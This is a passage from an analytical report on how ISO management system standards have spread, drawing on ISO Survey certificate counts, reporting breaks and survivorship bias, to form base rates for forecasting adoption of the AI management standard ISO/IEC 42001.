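# How past management standards spread, and what their adoption curves predict for AI governance

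## Management standards, certificates and base rates

A management system standard sets out how an organisation must run a process such as quality control, environmental protection or information security, not how good its products must be. The best-known ones come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body. An organisation that follows one can pay an outside auditor to check its work and issue a certificate. ISO publishes a yearly count of valid certificates, the ISO Survey, and decades of these counts show how mostly voluntary standards spread among firms worldwide. In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a management system standard for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC 42001. The counts for older standards are the best evidence available on how far and how fast it might spread.

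### What the standard requires of a firm

A hypothetical software firm of forty people sells a machine-learning program that ranks job applications. It wants to meet ISO/IEC 42001, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

The firm first writes down the scope of the system, meaning the products, teams and uses of AI it will cover. Its top managers then adopt an AI policy, which must commit the firm to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. They also assign the relevant roles to named people, including someone to make sure that the system conforms to the standard and someone to report to top management on how well it works. In a firm this small, one person may well do both.

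The risk assessment comes next and is probably most of the work. The firm lists what could go wrong, such as the program ranking older applicants lower. For each risk, it estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, judges the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. A separate impact assessment covers how the program's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect applicants. The firm then chooses controls, which are measures to limit each risk. An annex lists thirty-eight controls under nine headings, including recording where training data came from and giving staff a way to raise concerns. The firm may omit a control if it gives a reason, and it records its choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability".

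The remaining duties keep the system running. The firm audits itself at planned intervals, using auditors who can be impartial about the work they review. Top managers review the audit results, the monitoring data and past failures, and decide what to change. If a complaint reveals that the program has been ignoring part-time experience, the firm has to correct the fault, look for the cause, check that the correction worked and keep a record of each step.

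The text sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no test. Dhiman (2026), who compares it with American and European AI rules in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, from contracts or, in the European Union, from law. A strict firm and a fairly lax one can therefore both conform. An auditor can object that a firm left out an important risk, but has much less basis for objecting to how much risk the firm accepts.

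### From application to certificate

ISO does not audit organisations. Public or private certification bodies do the audits and issue the certificates, and they have to follow standards too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reprints much of both in a checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

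1. **Application.** The firm describes its scope, its sites, the work it outsources and any consultants who helped it. The certification body works out how long the audit will take. NSAI, the Irish standards authority, starts from the number of staff involved in the AI life cycle and adjusts for things like regulated sectors and sensitive uses.
2. **Stage 1.** Auditors read the documents and decide whether the firm is ready. Training slides from an accreditation body, IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), include among the aims of this stage a check on whether the firm is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews.
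3. **Stage 2.** Auditors interview staff, watch the work and sample records, to find out whether the firm does what its documents describe. They record each failing as a "nonconformity". The firm must correct a major one, and the certification body must verify the correction within six months or repeat stage 2. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
4. **Decision.** Somebody who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.
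5. **Upkeep.** The certificate normally runs for three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the full system, and carry out a recertification audit before the certificate expires. If the firm refuses these visits, the certification body suspends the certificate and can go on to withdraw it.

Because of the last step, a count of valid certificates includes only holders who still pay for audits and pass them. The count can therefore fall, unlike a running total of everyone who ever qualified.

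Firms pay the bodies that certify them, which creates a conflict of interest that the rules partly contain. A certification body may not advise its clients on their management systems or conduct their internal audits. For ISO/IEC 42001 clients, the ban extends to consulting on information security, data protection and risk management. The certification body must also demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its judgement. However, clients can still move their certificates to a competitor, and the consulting rules do not remove the incentive this creates to keep them satisfied.

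A national accreditation body examines certification bodies and accredits, or formally recognises, those that follow the international rules. Japan's ISMS-AC is typical. Its *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme* places it above the certification bodies and states that it certifies no organisations itself. Until the end of 2025 these national bodies belonged to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose roles have since passed to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. But the ISO Survey covers only accredited certificates, so it leaves out some real audits.

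Accreditation and auditing take time to set up for a new standard. Britain's national scheme granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, two years after the standard was published, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Auditors may be scarce too. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have four years of practical work in information technology or data protection and at least one year with AI systems. An audit leader must also have experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people can have had that experience at the start, so three information security audits are accepted instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Early growth may therefore be slow for reasons that have little to do with demand.

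### What a certificate proves

A certificate is evidence that an independent auditor sampled a firm's records and practices and found that its management system met the standard. That is useful to a buyer who cannot inspect the firm. The accreditation forum (IAF) and ISO have jointly stated what buyers should expect. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, on quality management, makes the fairly bold claim that the holder "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". It also says that the certificate does not ensure that every product conforms or imply that the product is superior. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001*, on environmental management, makes a weaker claim. It says that the holder is demonstrating a commitment to prevent pollution, which does not mean that the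 holder has prevented it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover just a few of a company's many AI products, because the standard uses "organization" to mean only the part of a larger entity that the AI management system covers. CEPA notes that Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations. A client may also tell the auditors beforehand that its source code or raw data is off limits. The certification body must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them, and postpone the audit if it cannot.

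The audit also does not establish that the firm obeys the law. The auditors look at whether the system helps the firm meet its legal duties, but a note in the rules says this is "not a legal compliance audit". The distinction matters in practice in Europe, where the standards bodies published a separate standard in July 2026 for duties under the EU's AI Act. CEPA describes the two standards as overlapping but not interchangeable.

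An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not cover the product, and it must carry a statement that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. A buyer of the forty-person firm's ranking program learns from the certificate that the firm has a process for assessing risks such as unfair ranking, and that a named person is responsible for the system. The buyer would have to find out some other way whether the ranking is fair.

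### Three older standards and the new one

Three standards supply most of the historical record, and each had a forerunner from BSI, the British standards body.

- ISO 9001, for quality, dates from 1987 and descends from BS 5750, BSI's *Quality systems* (1979).
- ISO 14001, for environmental management, dates from 1996, according to Wikipedia's *BSI Group*, and followed BS 7750, BSI's *Specification for environmental management systems* (1992).
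- ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, dates from 2005 and descends from the second part of BS 7799, BSI's *Information security management* (1998), which turned a code of practice from 1995 into a specification that auditors could check.

Large organisations helped shape two of these forerunners. BS 5750 drew on NATO and Ministry of Defence standards, as the trade magazine Laundry and Cleaning News recounts, and its military vocabulary annoyed civilian users. BS 7799 began with a group of companies that included BT, Shell, Unilever and Marks and Spencer, according to BSI's *Information Security* (2002).

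The forerunners also complicate any comparison at equal age, meaning the same number of years after ISO published each standard. Such a comparison favours the older three, because each had already spent between four and eight years in print as a British specification. For information security, accredited certification began well before ISO's version appeared in 2005. Humphries (2024), in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, counts 2024 as its twenty-fifth year. ISO/IEC 42001 had no such forerunner, and Dhiman describes it as the first certifiable standard for AI management.

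However, ISO now gives its management system standards a common structure, with identical clause numbers and titles, common core definitions and much identical text. A firm that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has an internal audit programme, a management review and a routine for corrective action, and can extend them to AI. Its certification body may combine the audits, provided that the AI part still meets every requirement on its own. Adding the new certificate should therefore cost such a firm less than meeting a first management standard cost a firm in 1987. It is hard to judge in advance whether this advantage outweighs the missing head start.

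### Base rates, reference classes and diffusion curves

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, which together are called the reference class. If two of ten earlier standards had passed 10,000 certificates by their tenth year, the base rate for that event would be 20 per cent. A forecaster who knew nothing else about an eleventh standard would start with that estimate.

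Choosing the reference class is the difficult part. ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 27001 come to mind first because they spread, but a class containing only well-known successes will produce forecasts that are too high. ISO also publishes management standards for preventing bribery and for road traffic safety, which few people outside those fields have heard of. These belong in the class as much as the famous three, because nobody can yet say whether ISO/IEC 42001 will become as well known as those three or remain obscure.

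A diffusion curve plots the number of adopters against time. It often has the shape of a stretched S. Few organisations adopt at first; then each new holder makes the certificate more familiar to buyers and competitors, and growth speeds up; later most of the organisations that would ever want a certificate have one, and growth slows. The level at which the curve flattens out is the ceiling. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic:

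N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here N(t) is the number of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth and m is the time when adoption reaches half of K.

The early part of the curve contains almost no information about K, the ceiling. Suppose two standards each start with 100 certificates and have the same r of 1 per year, so that the count at first grows about 2.7-fold annually. One has a ceiling of 10,000 and the other of 100,000. After two years they stand at roughly 690 and 730, a gap that ordinary noise in the data would hide. After eight years they stand at about 9,700 and 75,000. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so a curve fitted to its record alone could fit almost any ceiling. Past standards at least show which ceilings have occurred. The ceiling can also rise if a government or a large buyer makes certification a condition of doing business, and the count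 can fall if certificates lapse faster than new ones replace them.

This is one reason to begin with past cases before turning to the details of the new one. Another is that the backers of every management standard could have argued in its third year that it would spread very quickly, including those whose standards hardly spread at all. The argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that AI is everywhere, large developers already hold certificates, and regulation is coming. Starting from that argument gives a forecaster no way to know how reliable such arguments usually are. A forecaster who starts from the base rate can adjust it for what is really different this time, such as the common clause structure, and has to say how large the adjustment is and why.

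The number of organisations that will pay for an audit depends on budgets, buyers' demands and the supply of auditors. These probably change much more slowly than AI technology, so the 1990s can still be a guide to adoption, though the speed of AI makes them a less reliable one. A reference class of a dozen or so standards would give wide forecast ranges in any case.

The first quantity to forecast is the number of valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in future years. One certificate can cover many sites, so this number will not equal the number of sites or exactly match the number of firms. The second is the number and durability of AI developers' safety commitments, which are public promises to take stated safety measures. Durability is how long a promise stays in force before the developer weakens or drops it. The older standards are a less reliable guide to these commitments than to certificates,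 because a certificate expires, can be withdrawn by an outside auditor and is counted every year, whereas a developer can usually rewrite its own promise whenever it likes.

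## Certificate counts for quality, environment and information security

ISO first surveyed certificates in January 1993, when its quality standard, ISO 9001, was already in its sixth year. By the end of 2025, the quality standard had about 1.6 million valid certificates and the environmental standard about 740,000. The information security standard had almost 97,000 at the end of 2024. The long-run growth is clear, but several of the sharpest rises and falls come from changes in who reported to ISO and what they counted.

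### The three series

The table shows the number of valid certificates at the end of selected years. The number in brackets is the years since ISO published the standard. Figures marked "c." are rounded or are estimates from a published growth rate.

| Year | ISO 9001 (quality) | ISO 14001 (environment) | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 46,571 (6) | | |
| 1994 | 70,364 (7) | | |
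| 1995 | 127,349 (8) | | |
| 1996 | 162,701 (9) | | |
| 1997 | 223,299 (10) | | |
| 1998 | 271,847 (11) | | |
| 1999 | 343,642 (12) | | |
| 2000 | 457,834 (13) | 22,897 (4) | |
| 2001 | 510,349 (14) | 36,464 (5) | |
| 2002 | 561,767 (15) | 49,440 (6) | |
| 2003 | 497,919 (16) | 64,996 (7) | |
| 2004 | 660,132 (17) | 89,937 (8) | |
| 2005 | 773,867 (18) | 111,162 (9) | |
| 2006 | 896,929 (19) | c. 128,000 (10) | at least 4,645 (1) |
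| 2007 | 951,486 (20) | 154,572 (11) | 7,732 (2) |
| 2008 | 982,832 (21) | 188,815 (12) | 9,246 (3) |
| 2009 | 1,064,785 (22) | 223,149 (13) | 12,934 (4) |
| 2015 | 1,034,180 (28) | 319,496 (19) | 27,536 (10) |
| 2016 | 1,106,356 (29) | 346,189 (20) | 33,290 (11) |
| 2017 | 1,056,855 (30) | c. 362,000 (21) | |
| 2019 | c. 882,000 (32) | c. 311,000 (23) | c. 36,500 (14) |
| 2020 | 916,842 (33) | 348,218 (24) | 44,486 (15) |
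| 2022 | 1,265,216 (35) | 528,903 (26) | 71,549 (17) |
| 2023 | 837,978 (36) | 300,410 (27) | 47,291 (18) |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 (37) | 676,232 (28) | 96,709 (19) |
| 2025 | 1,611,729 (38) | 739,390 (29) | |

A retrospective table by ISO (2009) gives the ISO 9001 figures up to 2009, and ISO (2017) gives the 2015 and 2016 figures for all three standards. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary of the survey, gives the 2023 and 2024 figures. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), a notice by the accreditation forum's successor, gives the latest figures. ISO/IEC 27001 entered the survey in 2006. The figure for that year is the sum for Japan, Britain and India only, so the true total was higher.

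The standards grew at different speeds. ISO 14001 certificates increased by about 60% in 2001, according to ISO's first count for that year. ISHN's *ISO Survey 2007 shows ISO management systems standards implemented in 175 countries* reported 154,572 certificates in 2007. By 2012 there were 285,844 and annual growth had fallen to 9%, according to IEMA's *ISO reports global growth in certificated EMSs* (2013). ISO/IEC 27001 never had such a burst and has not slowed in the same way, growing by 20% in 2008, 21% in 2016 and 22% in 2020.

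At equal age, each standard has generally spread less than the one before it. ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 were almost level at six years, with 46,571 and 49,440 certificates. At ten years, ISO 9001 had 223,299, ISO 14001 had about 128,000 and ISO/IEC 27001 had 27,536. At nineteen years, the counts were 896,929, 319,496 and 96,709, in the same order. The nineteen-year comparison favours ISO/IEC 27001, because its count is from 2024, when ISO's data were probably more complete than before. ISO/IEC 27001 had 9,246 certificates at three years, the age ISO/IEC 42001 reaches in December 2026.

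### Voluntary reporting and revised figures

In 2005 the sources for ISO's survey included national standards institutes, accreditation bodies and certification bodies. By the next editions certification bodies, which took part voluntarily, had become the main source (ISO, 2007). In its notes on the 2020 edition, ISO (2021) warned that the survey "is not a database" and that participation changes from year to year. The absence of some certification bodies distorted that edition's ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 counts for Belgium, Korea, Mexico, Ireland and the Philippines.

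The consultancy Mesopartner points out that ISO does not publish a list of the certification bodies that answer its survey, because they compete with one another and guard their client data. If a country's count falls by a tenth, an outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether firms gave up their certificates or a large certification body did not respond.

ISO acknowledged the survey's weaknesses early on, writing in the 2005 edition that it "has never pretended to academic rigour in its compilation". ISO filled some gaps with estimates. For example, when the United States sent no 2005 figure for the car industry's quality standard, ISO repeated the 2004 figure.

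Some of the country figures are hard to believe. The same edition lists 87 ISO 14001 certificates in the Central African Republic, and 70 for car parts suppliers there. North Korea appears among the ten countries where ISO/IEC 27001 certification grew most in 2008, which suggests that South Korean certificates were recorded under the wrong country. Errors like these hardly affect the world total, but they can make comparisons between small countries unreliable.

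Later corrections also changed the shape of the curve. ISO first reported 408,631 quality management certificates at the end of 2000, up 19% in a year. The later series has 457,834, up 33%, with nearly all of the difference in Europe. The correction also cuts growth in 2001 from about 25% to 11%. Fitting a curve to these years would therefore give different results, because growth speeds up in the first version but jumps and then slows abruptly in the later one.

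### The falls in 2003 and after 2016

ISO periodically revises its standards and gives certified firms a deadline for moving to the new version, and these deadlines affect the certificate counts. The ISO 9001 count fell by 11% in 2003, from 561,767 to 497,919. The second number exactly matches the 2005 edition's count for the 2000 version of the standard alone, so the series must have dropped all certificates to older versions that year. Only 167,124 firms or so had moved by the end of 2002. About 330,000 more certificates to the new version were added in 2003, and the total rose by 33% in 2004, presumably in part because latecomers returned.

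A larger break began in the 2017 edition. In *The value of ISO certification*, an analysis for Britain's Chartered Quality Institute, Woods reports that the number of ISO 9001 certificates fell by 47,433, or 4%, that year. One reason was a change in what certification bodies reported. ISO had said since at least 2005 that it counted certificates, not sites, but many totals had included every site a certificate covered. From 2017, a certificate for twenty factories counted once. Italy alone reported 52,497 fewer certificates because of this change, more than the net loss worldwide.

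Woods expected the number of ISO 9001 certificates to fall further in 2018, as the deadline for the 2015 version passed. The total did keep falling, from 1,056,855 in 2017 (ISO 9001 Checklist, *Is ISO 9001 Global?*) to about 882,000 in 2019, a drop of some 17%. IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) implies the 2019 count, since it gives 916,842 certificates for 2020 after growth of 4% that year. ISO 14001 certificates fell by about 14% between 2017 and 2019.

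Most of this drop probably came from a change in definition, though it is unclear how much was a real loss. In 2020 ISO published sites separately and reported 1,298,666 for ISO 9001, well above the 1,106,356 "certificates" of 2016, which mixed certificates with sites. So the number of workplaces under the standard may not have fallen at all. The figures before and after 2017 are best treated as two separate series, with the earlier one somewhat too high.

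### The missing Chinese data and the new database

In the 2023 edition, certificate counts fell in one year by 34% for ISO 9001, 43% for ISO 14001 and 34% for ISO/IEC 27001. The cause was almost certainly missing data from China. Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, gives this explanation for the ISO 9001 drop and adds that nobody has explained why China did not report.

China had about 552,000 ISO 9001 certificates in 2022, according to Statista's *Countries with the highest number of valid ISO 9001 certificates worldwide* (2024). Subtracting these from that year's total leaves about 713,000 for the rest of the world, well below the 837,978 in the 2023 edition. Either the number outside China grew by 18% in a single year, or some Chinese certificates were still reported to ISO, perhaps through foreign certification bodies. Continued reporting seems more likely, because the rest of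 the world had only about 822,000 certificates in 2024.

GlobalSTD credits the 2024 edition's figures to a different source, IAF CertSearch, an online database of accredited certificates that the accreditation forum started in 2019. Uploading was voluntary at first, and the database held roughly half of the world's 2.4 million certificates. IAF (2024) made uploading mandatory for certification bodies from 26 October 2024. Johnston, whose company runs the database, reports in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* that 2,335 certification bodies took part and that more than 1.4 million certificates were added during the year of transition.

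IAF CertSearch's *ISO Survey* page now also offers the survey data from 1993 to 2024 for download, which makes it easy to plot all those years as one line and overlook the breaks in the data.

The new rule does not bind everyone in practice. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, states in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it will not object if certification bodies don't use the database, and that uploading may even be inadmissible unless the client has agreed in writing. DAkkS lists ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 among the particularly sensitive schemes, so German certificates may well be missing for both. Some German ISO/IEC 27001 certificates must still be counted, since Germany was among the ten countries with the most in 2024.

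These two consecutive breaks greatly exaggerate the growth in information security certificates. GlobalSTD shows ISO/IEC 27001 rising from 47,291 certificates in 2023 to 96,709 in 2024, an increase of 104%. But ISO had already counted 71,549 in 2022, so the increase over the two years to 2024 was 35%, or about 16% a year. At that rate, the count would have been about 83,000 in 2023, so around 36,000 of the 49,000 apparently new certificates in 2024 were probably ones that the 2023 edition had missed. Even 16% a year may be too high, because a compulsory database also includes certification bodies that never answered the voluntary survey.

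The 2025 edition came out in October 2026 and is probably a better guide to current growth, if it drew on the same database as the year before. Certificate counts for ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 each grew by 9.3%, though some of that growth could still come from certificates uploaded late. The edition also covers ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time.

### Where the certificates are

In 2024 China had 44% of all ISO 9001 certificates, 56% of those for ISO 14001 and 34% of those for ISO/IEC 27001. Its share of ISO 14001 certificates rose from 3% in 2001 to 11% in 2005 and 25% in 2009, when ISO (2009) counted 55,316 Chinese certificates. The share was 36% in the survey edition covered by IEMA's *Latest ISO 14001 data shows global growth* (2016).

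Other countries have followed very different paths, as the ISO 9001 counts show.

| | 2005 | 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 143,823 | 257,076 | 651,851 |
| Italy | 98,028 | 130,066 | 101,426 |
| India | 24,660 | 37,493 | 95,007 |
| Germany | 39,816 | 47,156 | 45,983 |
| Japan | 53,771 | 68,484 | 41,525 |
| United States | 44,270 | 28,935 | 28,783 |
| World outside China | 632,785 | 807,709 | 822,267 |

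Outside China, ISO 9001 had only 2% more certificates in 2024 than in 2009. The true growth was probably somewhat higher, because the 2009 figure includes some sites. Even so, the count outside China was nearly flat, which the world total does not show. Growth in India and elsewhere made up for losses in Japan and Italy. ISO 14001 certificates outside China, however, rose by about three quarters over the same period, from roughly 168,000 to 295,000.

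ISO 9001 certificates were at first concentrated in Europe, which had 81% of them in 1993, 47% in 2009 and 37% in 2017. Britain's head start with BS 5750 probably explains part of the early concentration. Britain also led when ISO first counted certificates to the 2000 version, with 8,501 of the 44,388 in December 2001. Its total peaked at 50,884 in 2004 and had fallen to 41,193 by 2009.

Short-term changes in a single country's certificate count are unreliable. Australia and New Zealand together lost 56% of their ISO 9001 certificates in 2007, which looks more like a reporting failure than a mass departure. ISO (2009) warned against "leaping to conclusions on the basis of the results from one year" in its highlights of the 2009 edition. Britain and Germany had surged in 2008 and then slowed, while Japan, another mature market, recovered in 2009.

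Information security had a different early leader, Japan, although the standard originated in Britain. In the 2006 survey Japan had 3,790 certificates, Britain 486 and India 369. Japan also had the largest growth of any country in 2009. By 2024 China led with 33,359, and no other country had more than 6,758. If the database is complete for Japan, the Japanese count had therefore less than doubled since 2006, while the world count had grown more than twelvefold since 2007. A register kept by a single accreditation body, such as Japan's ISMS-AC, would be a better check because it would not depend on a voluntary survey or on other countries' reporting.

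The United States has few certificates for the size of its economy, with 2% of the world total for ISO 9001, under 1% for ISO 14001 and about 4% for ISO/IEC 27001.

### Which industries hold them

In GlobalSTD's summary, metals and the wholesale and retail trade are the two largest sectors for ISO 9001, with about 48,000 certificates between them. Electrical equipment, machinery and "other services" complete the top five. The list for ISO 14001 is similar, but with construction instead of machinery. For ISO/IEC 27001, information technology leads with 4,671 certificates, more than four times as many as any other sector. Services had dominated that standard from the beginning, with 94% of its certificates in 2008 (ISO, 2009).

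The recent sector rankings cover only a minority of certificates. The five largest sectors for ISO 9001 have 96,903 certificates in total, out of almost 1.5 million. ISO's classification has 39 sectors, and none of the other 34 can be larger than the fifth, which has 13,652, so all 39 together can have at most about 561,000. At least 913,000 certificates, or 62%, must therefore have no sector code in the data. The same calculation gives minimums of 444,000 for ISO 14001 (66%) and 68,000 for ISO/IEC 27001 (71%). The real numbers are probably much higher, because most of the smaller sectors will be well below the fifth.

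The certificates with a sector code are unlikely to be a random sample, since some certification bodies and countries presumably record sectors more carefully than others. Some of the codes also look wrong. Textile producers appear as the fourth-largest sector for information security, ahead of health and social work. The broad pattern of factories and traders in quality and environment and IT firms in information security is believable, but the exact shares are not usable.

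### Timing and place, but not cause or quality

The counts are good evidence of when and where a standard spread, as long as readers allow for the breaks. They show, for instance, that ISO 9001 took fourteen years to pass half a million certificates and that East Asia overtook Europe sometime between 2009 and 2017.

Certificate counts are poor evidence of why certification declines. Japan's ISO 14001 count fell by a third between 2009 and 2015, from 39,556 to 26,069. Firms may have decided that the certificate was no longer worth the money, merged several certificates into one, or moved to certification bodies that did not report to ISO's survey. All three would look the same in the survey. ISO noted in 2009 that companies were replacing separate certificates with a single one for all their sites, and that some firms were moving from the general ISO 9001 standard to industry-specific versions.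 Both trends lower the count even if no firm stops managing quality.

The counts also weight every certificate equally, whether the audit behind it was thorough or hasty. Kline reports complaints that ISO 9001 audits have become worse and that auditors' pay has not risen for years, which might tempt some of them to cut corners. CertSearch helps against forgery, and IAF estimates that its team detects 20,000 fake certificates a year, but a genuine certificate from a careless auditor still passes that check.

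## Management standards that stayed small

Besides ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the 2024 ISO Survey covers thirteen less famous management standards. One of them, on workplace safety, has a very large number of certificates. The other twelve have a median of about 3,200, roughly a thirtieth of the number for ISO/IEC 27001.

### The rest of the survey

The table shows valid certificates at the end of each year. A dash means that the survey did not yet cover the standard.

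| Standard | Subject | First published | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 45001 | Workplace health and safety | 2018 | 190,429 | 397,339 | 542,527 |
| ISO 22000 | Food safety | 2005 | 33,735 | 45,459 | 59,521 |
| ISO 50001 | Energy use | 2011 | 19,721 | 27,631 | 38,482 |
| ISO 13485 | Medical devices | 1996 | 25,656 | 29,543 | 31,215 |
| ISO/IEC 20000-1 | IT services | 2005 | 7,846 | 27,009 | 27,332 |
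| ISO 37001 | Preventing bribery | 2016 | 2,065 | 5,901 | 9,952 |
| ISO 22301 | Business continuity | 2012 | 2,205 | 3,200 | 4,595 |
| ISO 39001 | Road traffic safety | 2012 | 936 | 1,550 | 1,880 |
| ISO 55001 | Management of physical assets | 2014 | – | 997 | 687 |
| ISO 28000 | Supply-chain security | 2007 | 520 | 521 | 322 |
| ISO 20121 | Sustainable events | 2012 | – | 247 | 154 |
| ISO 44001 | Business partnerships | 2017 | – | 118 | 110 |
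| ISO 29001 | Oil and gas suppliers | 2003 | – | 177 | 26 |

The 2020 figures come from ISO, the 2022 figures from ISO's overview, and the 2024 figures from GlobalSTD. ISO 29001 began as a technical specification and became a full standard only in 2020.

Without ISO 45001, the median for 2024 is about 3,200, the average of the two middle values, 4,595 and 1,880. These twelve standards together have 174,276 certificates, or 6% of the survey's total.

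Age explains only part of the gap. ISO/IEC 27001 had 27,536 certificates ten years after publication. At the same age, ISO 22301 had 3,200, ISO 39001 had 1,550, ISO 55001 had 687 and ISO 20121 had 247. ISO/IEC 20000-1 is probably the closest match for ISO/IEC 27001, since both date from 2005 and appeal mainly to IT firms, but ISO/IEC 27001 had three and a half times as many certificates in 2024.

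A standard can have few certificates without having failed. Only companies that make or service medical devices have much use for ISO 13485, and its 31,215 certificates may cover a large share of them. A small market doesn't explain the low count for ISO 39001, because almost any organisation with vehicles on the road could adopt it.

The five smallest standards all lost certificates between 2022 and 2024, although by then certification bodies had to upload their data. Some of the losses may not be real. The 2024 figure for ISO 28000 covers only the 2022 edition, so certificates to the older edition may be missing. The 85% fall in ISO 29001 certificates over two years also looks more like a reporting problem than a real decline.

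### Survivorship bias

A forecaster who averages the three famous standards introduces survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted or succeeded while ignoring those that disappeared. Using the full survey reduces this bias but does not remove it, because a standard enters the survey only after some success. ISO 28000 and ISO 39001 entered with the 2016 edition, when data from accredited sources became available (ISO, 2017). ISO 28000 was nine years old by then. *The ISO-Burg* (Ramaley, 2024) calls the sixteen standards in the survey the "most critical" ones, though one of them had 118 certificates at the time.

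Other management standards never appear in the survey. ISO's *New work item proposal* (2013), the document that led to ISO 45001, mentions one from 2009 for ship recycling and another, then in draft, for adventure tourism. Neither is among the sixteen. If four standards with fewer than 300 certificates each were added to the twelve, the median would fall from about 3,200 to about 500. But a standard missing from the survey isn't necessarily tiny. ISO 37301, on legal compliance, entered only with the 2025 edition, according to Global ACI, and may turn out to be fairly large.

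The bias also distorts explanations of growth. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) tracked 662,868 words that first appeared in the New York Times between 1990 and 2006. About 63% were mentioned only once, and only 3% ever reached ten mentions in a year. Denrell and Kovács ran the same statistical models on all the words and on those that had once been popular. A recent rise seemed to have a stronger effect on further growth in the popular group than in the full set. Their simulations produced this false momentum even when past rises had no effect on later ones.

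Suppose that every two years a separate coin toss decides whether each of sixteen standards doubles its number of certificates or stays the same. After four rounds, on average one standard will have doubled every time. Anyone who studies only that standard will see one doubling after another and may conclude that growth makes further growth more likely, even though the tosses are independent.

Word counts are a rough stand-in for management practices, and the sample includes misspellings. But the statistical problem is the same whatever the subject. Fast early growth is weaker evidence of later growth than the histories of the famous standards suggest.

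### ISO 45001 and its inherited users

ISO 45001 seems to be the main exception among recent standards, with 542,527 certificates after six years, compared with 49,440 for ISO 14001 at the same age. Most of the difference probably comes from an older standard, OHSAS 18001, which a group of standards bodies and certifiers outside ISO published in 1999.

ISO had twice declined to write a safety standard, in 1996 and 2007. The second time, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, had asked it not to. Opponents argued that each country's safety laws were enough and that the drafting process would not give workers a proper voice. By 2011, OHSAS 18001 and similar standards had reached 127 countries, including some whose representatives opposed an ISO version. When BSI proposed one again in 2013, the ILO still objected, but ISO went ahead.

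IAF's *Requirements for the Migration to ISO 45001:2018 from OHSAS 18001:2007* (2018) describes how certificate holders moved from the old standard to the new one. The group behind OHSAS 18001 endorsed ISO 45001 as its replacement and withdrew its own standard. Holders had three years to move, and any OHSAS certificate issued during that period expired when it ended. If the certification body checked the new requirements during a scheduled visit, it had to add at least one auditor-day. Some national laws referred to OHSAS 18001, and where a law required certification to it, the old certificates could remain valid for longer. UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2020), from Britain's accreditation body, reported that the migration deadline had been extended by six months, to 30 September 2021, because of the pandemic.

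The number of ISO 45001 certificates follows this timetable. IAF reported a 392% increase in 2020, which implies there were only about 38,700 a year earlier. The count more than doubled again by the end of 2022, after the deadline had passed. The ISO Survey never covered OHSAS 18001, so its data cannot show which firms migrated and which were new. Some must have been new, because the count kept rising and reached 599,532 in 2025.

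A fairer comparison counts ISO 45001's age from 1999. That makes it twenty-five years old in 2024, when it had 542,527 certificates, close to the 528,903 that ISO 14001 had at twenty-six. On that basis, it has grown at about the same pace as ISO 14001, and its rapid start mostly reflects existing certification under a new name.

### ISO 37001 and its few countries

ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, grew almost fivefold from a small base between 2020 and 2024. *The rise of ISO 37001*, an article by the compliance company Speeki, reports 7,894 certificates for 2023, about a third more than in 2022. Most larger standards appeared to shrink in 2023 because Chinese data were missing. ISO 37001 did not, presumably because China is not among the ten countries with the most certificates for it.

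Italy has 2,788 ISO 37001 anti-bribery certificates, Peru 2,359 and Indonesia 1,124, together 63% of the world total. The United States has 29. Italian firms hold many certificates of all kinds, but they have only 7% of ISO 9001 certificates, compared with 28% of those for ISO 37001. Peru is even more unusual, because it has nearly as many anti-bribery certificates as workplace safety ones (2,659), while worldwide the safety certificates outnumber the anti-bribery ones by about 55 to 1.

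The cause of this pattern is uncertain, but corporate liability law may play a part. Italy and Peru allow a company to escape liability for bribery by its staff if it already had an effective prevention programme, and a certificate might help to show that it did. But Britain and Spain have similar defences, and Spain has only 158 certificates and Britain at most 155. Pressure from public buyers may also contribute. Engineering services and construction, which depend heavily on public contracts, are among the leading sectors for ISO 37001. However, only 181 certificates are recorded in the two sectors combined, because very few of the records include a sector.

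Whatever the cause, the world total depends mostly on what happened in a few countries. If adoption in Italy and Peru had followed Spain's pattern, ISO 37001 would have had about 5,100 certificates in 2024, roughly half its actual number.

### ISO 22301 and a need that everyone accepts

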